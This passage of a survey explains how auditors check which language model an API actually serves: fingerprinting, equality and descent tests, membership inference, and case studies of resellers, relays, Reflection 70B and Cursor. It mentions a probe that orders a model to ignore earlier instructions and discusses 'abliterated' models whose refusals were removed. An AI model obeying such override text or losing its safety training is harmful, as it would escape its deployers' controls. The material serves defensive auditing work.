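| Facts about the model | The size of its training data; the date its data ends |
| Harmful request | How to build a bomb |
| Opinion that safety training has shaped | Whether climate change is a pressing issue; whether 9/11 was real |
| Mixed languages | A greeting in French, English and Spanish |

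The replies about training data are mostly invented, but the inventions differ between models. The order to ignore earlier instructions is meant to override the application's system prompt, and in one example it raised accuracy by 4%.

LLMmap first uses a ready-made text-processing model to turn each question and each reply into a list of 1,024 numbers. A small network with about eight million weights then compresses each question-and-reply pair to 384 numbers, combines all eight pairs, and outputs a score for each candidate model. Pasquini and colleagues trained the network on 42 models. They ran each model in 75 simulated applications with different system prompts and sampling settings. Some applications also added retrieved documents to the prompt. The test applications used system prompts that did not appear in training.

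LLMmap identified the right model 95.3% of the time with all eight probes and about 90% of the time with only the first three. Everyday requests also work if there are enough of them. Sets of 30 prompts drawn at random from the Alpaca collection reached about 90% accuracy.

An open-set version drops the fixed list of candidates. The network outputs a signature of 384 numbers, and the auditor looks for the nearest one in a database that anyone can extend without retraining the network. It was right 91% of the time for models used in training and 81% for models added to the database later. A further check, meant to recognise models with no stored signature, was right 82% of the time on entirely new models. An auditor looking for a secret fine-tune would depend on this check, and a slightly altered old model should be harder to recognise than an entirely new one.

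### Random numbers that aren't random

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and their biases differ from model to model. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models 30 times to name a random number between 1 and 100. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly 53. GPT-4o favoured 42, 37 and 57, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time.

The fingerprint is a table of how often a model gives each answer. To compare two tables, $P$ and $Q$, Bruckner uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

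$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = H\!\left(\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(H(P) + H(Q)\big), \qquad H(P) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is zero if a model always gives the same answer and grows as its answers spread out. The divergence is 0 if the tables are identical, because averaging them changes nothing, and 1 if they have no answer in common.

Suppose an auditor collects 30 answers from a reference model and 30 from each of two APIs advertised as serving it. The counts are invented.

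| Answer | Reference | First API | Second API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 15 | 12 | 6 |
| 37 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| 57 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 47 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

The reference has an entropy of 1.485 bits and the second API 0.722. The average of the two tables has 1.802, so the divergence is

$$1.802 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1.485 + 0.722) \approx 0.70$$

The first API's divergence from the reference is about 0.01. In Bruckner's data, the median divergence on a single question was 0.075 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.489 between different models. The first API therefore looks like the reference, and the second doesn't.

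A single question is weak evidence, since GPT-4o and Qwen3-Max both often answer 42 when asked for a number. Bruckner used ten questions, including requests for a colour, a city and a coin flip, and asked each in four languages. The fingerprint distance is the average divergence over the 40 combinations of question and language. Collecting fingerprints for 165 models through OpenRouter took about 326,000 requests and cost $34.44.

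Bruckner tested the method on true claims, where both halves of the data came from one model, and false claims, where they came from two. The error rate was 7.3% at the threshold where the method rejected true claims as often as it accepted false ones. It rose to 10.6% with only eight of the 40 combinations, or about 120 requests, and to 23.3% with only one combination. These figures slightly overstate the method's accuracy, because most of the false claims paired unrelated models, which are easier to separate than a model and its own fine-tune, and both halves of each true claim came from the same period and mix of providers.

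A model is harder to identify when the provider changes. The typical distance was 0.140 between halves of one model's data, 0.227 between two providers serving the same model, and 0.463 between different models. Ten of 34 pairs of providers serving the same model were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. The distance between GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure and GPT-4 from OpenAI was 0.392. As with the equality tests, the distance can't show the cause of such gaps. The method also excludes models with a hidden reasoning phase that the customer can't turn off.

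Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, closely matched the open-weight model Qwen3-235B, at a distance of 0.141. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding and makes no accusation. A distance this small is typical of two samples of the same model, but it would be about the same if Writer had fine-tuned Qwen without changing these one-word answers.

### Recognising a model by its style

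Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, can identify a model without special questions. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 replies from each of five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 replies per model and tested it on the rest, one reply at a time. It identified the correct model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

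The researchers then destroyed parts of the text to find out what the classifier was using, retraining it each time.

| What remained of each reply | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full text | 97.1% |
| The words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9% |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| A translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Only the formatting, such as headings and bold type | 73.1% |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |
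| The letters in random order | 39.1% |

Much of what identifies a model is its word choice. GPT-4o often used "certainly" and "overall", while Claude often used "according to" and "based on". But the classifier still did well on translations, which contain none of the original words, so the models' responses must also differ in content.

Accuracy falls as the candidates become more alike. Sun and colleagues got 59.8% when they used the classifier to separate four sizes of Qwen2.5, where guessing would score 25%. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of Llama models and got between 61% and 72%, where guessing would score 50%. An auditor can make up for this by collecting more replies. If a classifier identifies the source of about 60% of single replies correctly, and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 101 replies is correct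 about 98% of the time.

That remedy fails when accuracy on single replies is no better than guessing, as it was for the quantized models Cai and colleagues tested. They trained classifiers to distinguish each of four open-weight models, with 7 billion to 72 billion weights, from its own 8-bit copies. They tried two 8-bit formats and four kinds of classifier, including the one Sun and colleagues had found best. All 32 accuracies were between 48.7% and 51.7%.

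Model Equality Testing reliably detected an 8-bit copy of Llama-3 70B from its replies, so at least some models reply differently from their altered copies. A style classifier has a harder task because it must identify the model from a single reply.

### Why a robust fingerprint can't reveal fine-tuning

Anyone who builds a fingerprint has to decide which differences it should ignore. LLMmap counts a model with a new system prompt as the same model, so its designers looked for probes whose replies the system prompt barely affects. A fingerprint can also count fine-tuned copies as the same model, which developers need when they want to prove that someone else's model descends from theirs. But the search then favours probes whose replies fine-tuning barely changes, so an auditor who gets a match can't tell whether the API serves the named model or a fine-tuned version of it.

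The alternative is to treat each fine-tuned version as a separate model, but then the auditor needs samples from each one. LLMmap shows that this works for published fine-tunes. Six of its 42 candidates were fine-tuned versions of other candidates, and it identified each 92% to 98% of the time. It did worst on an original model, Llama-3-70B, which it identified 84% of the time, mainly because it confused that model with closely related models such as Smaug, a fine-tuned version from Abacus.AI.

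With a secret fine-tune, however, the auditor has no samples. To test such cases, Pasquini and colleagues computed signatures for five fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B that were not on the list. Developers had trained four of them, one each for medicine, tool use, general instructions and logic puzzles. The fifth was an "abliterated" version, which no longer refuses harmful requests. Of the five changes, this one would worry a regulator most, but in this small sample it altered the signature least, because the model answered most of the probes as before. The medical version's signature was the furthest from the original's. That model still refused to explain how to build a bomb, but in different words, and it now said that OpenAI had developed it.

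Fine-tuning can also replace a model's style. Sun and colleagues took the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which had no chat training yet, and fine-tuned both on the same ChatGPT dialogues. The accuracy of a classifier trained to tell the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. They also fine-tuned two copies of a Qwen base model, one on Llama's replies and the other on Gemma's, and a classifier told the copies apart 98.9% of the time. So the style came far more from the fine-tuning data than from the original weights. A chat model with a settled style may change less, but Bruckner found one case where extensive retraining had a similar effect. Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, derived from Llama 3.3, gave one-word answers closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama.

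A classifier can also detect smaller changes if it is trained on examples of them. Modarres and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with LoRA, scaled the change up and down, and found that LoRA versions of the same model could still be told apart by their text. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, made 36 LoRA versions of a small Qwen model, using datasets from five subjects, and trained a classifier to identify the subject from the generated text. It was right 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In both studies, the researchers knew the original model and had made the altered versions themselves. An outside auditor could do the same for an open-weight model, but would have to guess what kind of fine-tuning to imitate.

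An auditor can also combine a fingerprint that survives changes to the model with an equality test that is sensitive to them. If the fingerprint matches the advertised model but the equality test finds a different output distribution, the API is probably serving a variant of that model. Fine-tuning should produce this result, but so would quantization or a hidden system prompt.

### Seventeen unofficial resellers

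Zhang and colleagues used these two tests on resellers, which customers often use to reach models that are expensive or unavailable in their country. They took papers with published code from two 2024 conferences, searched the code for unofficial API addresses, and then looked on the code-sharing site GitHub for other projects using the same addresses. They found 17 services used in 187 research papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four services had shut down by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

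The researchers audited three of the most popular services in depth. Each sold the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, for a total of 24 endpoints. After the newer models were added to its list, LLMmap identified a model other than the advertised one on 11 endpoints (45.83%). On three more, it identified the advertised model, but the endpoint's signature was over 25% further from the stored signature than the official API's was. The MMD test detected a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons between a reseller and the official API.

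Zhang and colleagues also tried both methods on six endpoints they set up themselves, three honest and three with a swapped model. LLMmap wrongly flagged an honest endpoint 3% of the time. At that rate, we would expect less than one false alarm among 24 endpoints, so at least some of the 11 mismatches probably reflect real differences. But every model in that check was on LLMmap's list, so we can't tell from it how reliable the names are when the true model isn't listed.

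Some of LLMmap's identifications are hard to believe. On two services, it identified "GPT-5" as GLM-4-9B, an open-weight model with only 9 billion weights. Those endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, while Qwen2.5-7B, a model similar in size to GLM-4-9B, scored 3.33% on the same problems. The true model may not have been on LLMmap's list, leaving GLM-4-9B as the nearest entry. This is a simpler explanation than the researchers' suggestion that a substitute can perform about as well as the advertised model on standard tasks. In two other cases, LLMmap matched the endpoint to a larger, more expensive relative of the advertised model, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and a reseller trying to save money has little reason to make that swap.

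A fingerprint match can also be misleading. All three services passed the fingerprint check for Gemini-2.5-flash, even though the model had done far worse on medical exam questions through them than through the official API. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the resellers served the real model but turned its reasoning down or off to save money.

### Twenty relays and two frontier models

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of doubtful names by not trying to name the substitute model. They studied 20 relays (services that forward requests to a model provider) that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price, and the other ten charged the official price or more.

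For each model, the researchers chose 25 questions that it could answer but that at least two of three cheaper models usually got wrong. They asked each question five times through the relay and five times through the official API, and flagged a relay if its accuracy differed significantly from the API's on either model. The largest gap was at a cheap relay where "Claude Opus 5" got 40.9% of the answers right, compared with 100% through the official API.

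The test flagged seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the other ten. This is only weak evidence that cheap relays are worse, because a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if price didn't matter, and the researchers hadn't chosen the relays at random.

In simulated mixtures of replies, the test always detected a relay that sent a quarter of its Opus requests to Claude Haiku 4.5. When a relay sent a quarter of its Astra requests to GPT-6 Luna, one of the three cheaper models, the test detected it only 4% of the time, rising to 78% when the relay sent half. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers had picked the questions using replies from the same cheaper models.

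Wu and colleagues repeated the measurements 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model. The test flagged nine both times, 19 neither time, and seven only once. One relay that charged the official price matched the official Astra in the first round but scored 25 points lower in the second. Some of its replies said that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, but others to the same question were correct. This pattern would fit a relay that had started sending some requests to an older model, but Wu and colleagues don't name one.

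A relay can also lower a model's accuracy without replacing it, by adding text to the prompt. One of the flagged relays that charged the official price reported about 59,500 more input tokens per request than the official API did for the same input. It may have been adding a very long system prompt or counting tokens differently. In an early pilot, Opus answered 6 of 40 questions correctly when the prompt contained an instruction about refusals, and 20 of 40 without it.

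## Which model does it descend from, and what was it trained on?

A model descends from another if its developer started from the other model's weights and then changed them, for example by fine-tuning. A text is a member of a model's training set if the developer trained the model on it at any stage. A test of descent should work even on a fine-tune the auditor has never seen, which identifying a model from a closed list can't do.

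We can establish what a model was trained on without establishing which model it descends from, and vice versa. The research group EleutherAI trained one series of its Pythia models on a text collection called the Pile, and another series on the same collection with duplicates removed. As Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, the two datasets are almost identical, so nearly any passage from one appears in both. Yet neither series descends from the other. Conversely, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the coding tool Cursor's Composer 2.5 model is built on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, but Cursor has not disclosed the data it added.

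### Agreeing more often than unrelated models do

Fine-tuning usually leaves most of a model's habits in place. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, use this to test for descent. The auditor sends $T$ short random prompts to a suspected parent $f$ and to the served model $g$, and counts how often both give the same first token:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\{f(x_j) = g(x_j)\}$$

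The prompts should be hard to continue. "To be or not to" would be useless, because almost every model continues with "be". If the API samples at random, the auditor repeats each prompt and takes the most common answer.

No fixed value of $\mu$ proves descent, since unrelated models also agree some of the time. The auditor therefore measures how often the served model agrees with several control models, which do similar work to the suspected parent but are known not to be ancestors of the served model. The suspected parent has to beat every control by more than chance would allow. If $\mu_i$ is the agreement with control $i$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of $\mu$ and $\mu_i$, the usual statistic is

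$$z = \frac{\mu - \mu_i}{\sqrt{2\bar\mu(1-\bar\mu)/T}}$$

Suppose that over 1,000 prompts the served model agrees with the suspected parent 42% of the time and with three controls 35%, 31% and 24% of the time. The values of $z$ are 3.2, 5.1 and 8.6, and all three p-values are below 0.001. Because there are three comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the largest below 0.05. All three meet these thresholds, so the auditor can report a match. With the same percentages from only 100 prompts, $z$ for the closest control would be 1.0 and the auditor could not report a match.

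Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two collections of popular models from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. One had ten possible parents and models of 1 billion to 4 billion weights, and the other had 57 possible parents and models of under 1 billion weights. The test had to pick the parent from these candidates. In the table, "correct" is the share of its picks that were right, and "traced" is the share of derived models whose parent it found.

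| Prompts per model | Larger models: correct | Larger models: traced | Smaller models: correct | Smaller models: traced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With more prompts, the test identifies more of the true parents but also gives more wrong answers, because it begins to pick up weak similarities between models with no common ancestor. The 5% significance level limits only the chance that luck in the choice of prompts makes the suspected parent look closer than the controls, so it doesn't prevent these errors. For example, two medical models trained independently may really be closer to each other than either is to a general-purpose model, and then the test will wrongly report descent.

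A lot therefore depends on the controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, the share of correct answers fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones. An auditor who suspects a company of reusing a coding model needs other coding models as controls. Even those may not be enough, since Kuditipudi and colleagues found that models trained independently on similar data can resemble each other more than a model resembles its own fine-tune.

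As with other fingerprints that survive fine-tuning, a match doesn't show whether the provider altered the parent at all.

### Prompts built to survive fine-tuning

Random prompts carry little information each. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, instead build prompts for one particular base model, in a method they call LLMPrint. Each prompt begins with "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary" and ends with a string of tokens that a search program has chosen. The program wants the base model to prefer one token, $w^+$, slightly over another, $w^-$, and to prefer both over everything else. If $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the scores of the two tokens and $z_k$ is the score of any other token, it looks for the ending that minimises

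$$-\ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z^+-z^-)}} + \alpha\,|z^+-z^-| + \beta \max\Big(0,\ \ln\sum_{k} e^{z_k} - z^+\Big)$$

The first term rewards a preference for $w^+$, the $\alpha$ term keeps that preference small, and the $\beta$ term keeps the pair likely relative to other tokens. A small preference is more distinctive than a large one because an unrelated model is unlikely to share it.

The auditor then sends about 300 of these prompts to the served model, 100 times each, and records which token of each pair comes up more often. The test indicates descent if the served model's preferences match the base model's much more often than unrelated models' preferences do.

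Border inputs use ties to detect the slightest change in a model, but LLMPrint can use near-ties to look for descent because it still works when many of its 300 preferences change. Suppose unrelated models match half of those preferences on average, with a standard deviation of three percentage points. A fine-tune that kept only 65% of its parent's preferences would still be five standard deviations above that average.

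With text-only access, LLMPrint detected 86.7% to 96.1% of the models fine-tuned from each of five base models. It wrongly flagged 0% to 1.5% of unrelated models. The fine-tunes it missed often performed much worse than their base models. Those from Mistral 7B, for example, scored about a fifth lower on general benchmarks. Building LLMPrint's prompts requires the base model's weights, and the 300 prompts for Llama-3-8B took about 60 hours to build on one GPU.

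### Chat formats can hide the resemblance

These two sets of error rates may not hold for an ordinary chat service. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tested both methods on 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, prompting each chat model in its own conversation format. The AUC was 0.556 for the agreement test and 0.516 for LLMPrint, both close to random guessing. LLMPrint had scored between 0.96 and 0.99 on fine-tuned models in its developers' text-only experiments.

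The chat format seems to be mostly responsible. In Stemma's experiments, the agreement test's AUC rose to 0.988 when every model received plain text. But a chat API normally adds the format itself, and the customer can't turn it off. It helps somewhat if the auditor applies a chat format to the reference copy too. When the suspected parent was a chat model and both sides used chat formats, the agreement test reached 0.722 and LLMPrint 0.615.

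Stemma, their own method, tests for inherited mistakes, because a shared right answer is weak evidence of descent when many models give it. It uses multiple-choice questions on which the parent confidently gives the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options, and discards those on which an unrelated model tends to make the same mistake. In one example with 40 such questions, the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the same wrong answer as its parent on 39, while an unrelated Qwen model did so on 10.

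Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs among the 770 tested, at a 1% false-alarm rate. It also remained effective when the researchers added system prompts or retrieved documents, or changed the sampling settings. These results come from Stemma's own developers, but they also reported that the agreement test had a slightly higher AUC than Stemma on plain text.

### The order of the training data

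All three methods infer descent from resemblance, so similar training data can mislead them. Kuditipudi and colleagues found a signal that similar data can't produce. Developers usually shuffle their training data, and models retain text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. A model that descends from a particular training run should therefore give slightly higher probabilities to passages from late in that run, while a model trained separately on the same passages in a different order should not. The researchers call the effect palimpsestic, after reused parchment that keeps traces of older writing.

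Let $t_i$ be the position of passage $x_i$ in the original run. The test statistic is the rank correlation between position and the served model's log probability for the passage, measured against a reference model trained independently of that run:

$$\rho = \mathrm{corr}\left(\ln \frac{p_{\text{served}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_i)},\ t_i\right)$$

The reference model removes much of the variation caused by some passages being easier to predict than others. If the served model is unrelated to the run, then with $n$ passages, $\rho\sqrt{(n-2)/(1-\rho^2)}$ follows a known distribution in which values above about 1.6 are rare.

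The correlation is tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of data. If $\rho$ is 0.01, 10,000 passages give a test statistic of 1, which could easily occur by chance, while a million passages give 10, which almost never would. The false-alarm rate is exact because a random shuffle can't correlate, except by chance, with a model trained independently of it, even on similar data.

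The researchers tested 29 models fine-tuned from Pythia and 12 fine-tuned from OLMo, another family with public training data. The p-value was at most $10^{-8}$ for all but four of the Pythia models and below $10^{-4}$ for every OLMo model. They also found an apparent error in Pythia's documentation. The model published as pythia-2.8b-deduped follows the order of the Pile before duplicates were removed, with a p-value of $10^{-60}$.

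The obstacle is that the auditor needs the original training data in the order it was used, which few developers publish, and the probabilities that the served model gives to passages the auditor chooses. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. If the API returns only text, the auditor can estimate the probabilities by sending the beginning of a passage, seeing which token comes next, and repeating this along the passage. In a simulation, even one request per estimate gave low p-values. The main experiments scored about 100,000 tokens for each Pythia model and 5 million for each OLMo model, so this method could take a very large number of requests.

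Sometimes an auditor has only text that somebody else generated, such as a suspected bot's posts. One version of the test counts eight-token phrases that the text shares with successive parts of the training data. On a Pythia model without fine-tuning, the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens of text and 0.025 with 1.28 million.

A developer needs far less text if they repeat the last part of the training run on reshuffled data. They then test whether the suspicious text is more probable under the original model than under the copies trained on reshuffled data. For a 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014. In experiments on very small models, however, this version of the test stopped working once the model had been fine-tuned on 1% as many documents as its original training run used.

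### Testing whether a model trained on a given text

None of these methods reveals what a provider added to the base model. For that an auditor needs membership inference, which tests whether particular texts were in the training data. Models give higher probabilities to text they trained on, but they also give high probabilities to any ordinary sentence. The auditor therefore uses the same likelihood ratio against a reference model as in the test of training order:

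$$s(x) = \ln p_{\text{served}}(x) - \ln p_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

If the provider advertises an open-weight model, the released version is a natural reference. In the earlier example, a provider secretly fine-tuned such a model on court judgments. If the released version had already been trained on those judgments, both terms of the score would be higher, so a high score would still point to training after the release.

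Training on some judgments would also make the model better at predicting judgments in general. The auditor should therefore score similar judgments that the provider can't have used, such as ones that a court published after the suspected fine-tuning. Here are some invented averages per token.

| Text | Served model | Released model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected judgments | −1.70 | −2.10 | 0.40 |
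| Later judgments | −1.95 | −2.12 | 0.17 |

Based on the later judgments, general training on legal language seems to account for about 0.17 of the score. If those judgments are as hard to predict as the suspected ones, the other 0.23 is evidence that the provider trained on the suspected ones. The auditor also has to keep the comparison texts from the provider, which could otherwise train on them and erase the difference.

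Fine-tuning data should be much easier to detect than data from a model's initial training, or pre-training. Pre-training covers hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens, and the model may see each passage only once or twice. Kuditipudi and colleagues review earlier research which found that the probability a model assigns to a passage jumps when the model first trains on it, then drifts back as training continues. Fine-tuning comes last, so little or nothing overwrites its data. The fine-tuning set is also often small enough for the developer to train the model on it many times.

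*EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) uses this kind of memory to detect stolen models. Before releasing a model, its owner fine-tunes it with LoRA on 100 ordinary news texts for 10 or 20 passes. The owner also trains a reference model on 1,000 other texts from the same collection. If someone else's model later turns out to remember the 100 texts, it probably descends from the owner's, because nobody else is likely to have trained on exactly those texts.

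A memorised text should be noticeably more probable than slightly reworded versions of it. For a model $M$, this advantage is

$$V_M(x) = \ln p_M(x) - \text{average of } \ln p_M(x') \text{ over reworded versions } x'$$

and EverTracer compares $V$ for the suspected model with $V$ for the reference model. The researchers set the threshold so that it flagged 5% of texts the model had never seen. It then flagged 97% to 100% of the planted texts in four models with 7 billion or 8 billion weights, before anyone had tried to remove the fingerprint. An unrelated model should have about five of its 100 texts flagged, so the verdict on the whole model is much more certain than the verdict on any single text.

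Training a model 20 times on the same 100 texts creates close to ideal conditions for the detector. A provider that trained only once on a large dataset would leave a fainter trace. The method also needs the model's probabilities for text that the auditor supplies, but APIs that return log probabilities usually give them only for tokens the model generates.

A more basic limit of every membership test of this kind is that the auditor must already have some of the suspected data. Someone who suspects a provider of training on a hospital's letters needs some of those letters. If the test finds nothing, the provider may still have trained on other data.

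### Planted records

Data owners can make the test easier by preparing for it. For example, a website's owner could generate two random strings for each of 20 pages, toss a coin to choose which string to publish on each page, and keep the other secret. Later, the owner could check which string in each pair a served model assigns a higher probability.

A model that never trained on the pages has no way to know how the coins fell. It prefers the published string half the time, and the probability that it does so on all 20 pages is

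$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

The owner doesn't need a reference model, because the coin tosses made the two strings of each pair interchangeable.

A score below 20 can also be evidence of training. A model that wasn't trained on the pages prefers the published string on 15 or more of the 20 only 2.1% of the time, and on 18 or more only 0.02% of the time. If training raises the probability of preferring the published string to 0.75 on each page, the model will score 15 or more about 62% of the time. An owner who expects a weak effect should therefore plant more than 20 records.

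For the result to be reliable, the owner should deposit the pairs with a third party in advance, so that nobody can later say the owner chose the winners after seeing the scores. The served model must not have web search, or it could look up the published strings without having trained on them. To show that the provider fine-tuned an open-weight model, the owner has to publish the strings after that model's release. The test can still miss training that took place, because a developer may discard random strings as junk when cleaning its data.

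### Traces of watermarked text

A watermark can work in a similar way without anyone keeping a copy of the text. In a common design, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine how the vocabulary is split in half at each position, and the model that writes the text slightly favours one half. Another model trained on enough of this text may pick up some of the bias, which the key holder can then look for in its replies.

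Suppose an unrelated model picks a favoured token 50% of the time, and a model trained on watermarked text does so 51% of the time. The difference is two standard deviations in 10,000 tokens and more than six in 100,000. The count should include each combination of preceding tokens only once, because repeated phrases add no new evidence.

This would suit an AI company that suspects a rival of training on its model's replies, since the company needs its key but not the replies the rival used. The result is evidence about training data, not about descent, because the rival's model may have started from different weights. Later fine-tuning may gradually remove the bias. Kuditipudi and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning often destroyed watermarks built into a base model.

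### Reflection 70B

On September 5, 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the startup HyperWrite, announced a model called Reflection 70B. He described it as a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and as the best open-source model in the world. VentureBeat (2024) reported that outside testers struggled to reproduce its benchmark scores. According to The Decoder, the model available through a private API did much better than the publicly downloadable weights, but testers couldn't confirm which model was answering. Users came to suspect that the API was passing their requests to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

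Some of their evidence came from replies that referred to Claude, which is weak evidence because models often misidentify themselves after training on other models' text. After Reflection's training data became public, a Reddit user searched it and found many instances of "as an AI language model", a phrase typical of ChatGPT.

Participants in *Report*, a Hugging Face thread started by the user gileneo, also pointed to how the API split text into tokens. In principle this is much better evidence, because developers use different tokenizers (the programs that split text) and fine-tuning normally doesn't change the tokenizer. If the API cut off replies at points that fitted Claude's tokenizer and not Llama's, fine-tuning Llama wouldn't explain the cutoffs.

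Other users disputed all this. In a second thread by gileneo, one said they couldn't reproduce any of the reported replies. Another answered that this failure supported the accusation, because the first user had run the downloaded weights and the accusation was that the API served something else. A hidden system prompt could also have made the API's replies differ from those of the downloaded weights.

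Nobody admitted to using Claude. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data and run the API, published an account about a month later. He confirmed that some of the odd behaviour could be reproduced but denied that the API had used Claude or filtered words from its replies. He blamed a bug in the evaluation code for some of the inflated scores, and fixing it lowered the score on one set of mathematics problems from 79.7% to 70.8%. He released weights and training data so that others could check. A Reddit user objected that a month was long enough to train a new model that would sometimes claim to be Claude.

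The outputs are good evidence that the API and the downloaded weights behaved differently. The claim that Claude was behind the API is plausible but unproven. Server logs from early September could have shown what the API was serving then, but weights released a month later can't.

### Cursor's Composer 2

Cursor released its coding model Composer 2 on March 19, 2026. In the launch post, Cursor credited the model's improvement to its "first continued pretraining run", as *The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2* (2026) recounts, but did not name the model it had started from.

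According to VentureBeat, a developer known as Fynn found out within hours from metadata, without analysing the model's replies. Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a program that records requests, and saw that the requested model's identifier contained "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The name points to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and "rl" suggests reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results. Fynn was lucky to get this metadata, because Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model and soon blocked it for this one too.

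The admissions that followed are stronger evidence than the identifier, which is only a label. Cursor's Lee Robinson confirmed the connection within hours, and co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that leaving it out had been a mistake. Moonshot posted a statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), that it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation", and described Cursor's access as part of an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) then named Kimi K2.5 as the base model.

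Evidence from the model's behaviour played a minor part. Moonshot's head of pre-training, Yulun Du, commented publicly on the similarity between the two models' tokenizers in posts that were later deleted. A shared tokenizer is consistent with descent but doesn't prove it, because a developer can adopt another company's tokenizer and train a model from scratch.

A test based on resemblance might have found no unusual agreement between Composer 2 and Kimi, even though Composer 2 descends from Kimi. Nikolić and colleagues assume that cost usually prevents developers from changing a model so much that it no longer resembles its parent. But Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base, so Cursor's own training used roughly three times as much.

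## Has the safety training been removed?

A customer who knows that Composer 2 descends from Kimi K2.5 still doesn't know whether it refuses dangerous requests as reliably as Kimi does. A provider can fine-tune a model and leave it safe. The medical version of Llama-3.1-8B in the LLMmap experiments, for example, still refused to explain how to build a bomb. A hidden system prompt can also make a model unsafe even if the provider keeps the promised weights. Equality tests flag both harmless and harmful fine-tuning, so an auditor who cares about safety has to test it directly.

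For practical purposes, a deployed model has lost its safety training if it helps with harmful requests much more often than the intact model does under the same conditions. Most of the difficulty is in comparing the two models under the same conditions.

### Counting refusals

The direct test is to send a fixed list of harmful requests to both the API and the intact model, and compare how often each refuses. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) built a widely used list of 330 requests in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, with 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibit, such as malware and fraud. GPT-4 scores each reply from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of replies that score 5. The harmfulness and refusal rates don't always add up to 100%, because a vague or useless answer counts toward neither.

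How many requests the auditor needs depends on the size of the drop. If the intact model refuses a share $p_1$ of requests and the altered one a share $p_2$, with average $\bar p$, the usual approximation for the number of requests per side is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For refusal rates of 95% and 80%, the numerator is about 1.69 and the denominator is 0.0225, so the auditor needs about 75 requests per side. Distinguishing 95% from 90% takes about 435 requests per side. With a list of 330 requests, the auditor can detect a fall from 95% to about 89% but will often miss a smaller one.

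These are numbers of distinct requests. Sending 75 requests ten times each is not equivalent to sending 750 different ones, because a model that refuses a request once will usually refuse it again.

### What else changes the refusal rate

The system prompt can substantially change how often a model gives harmful replies. Qi and colleagues tested the unmodified GPT-3.5 Turbo under four system prompts and got harmfulness rates of 0%, 1.8%, 4.5% and 5.5%. On 330 requests, the highest rate is 18 harmful replies and the lowest is none. An auditor who compared those two results would find a statistically significant difference even though the model was the same.

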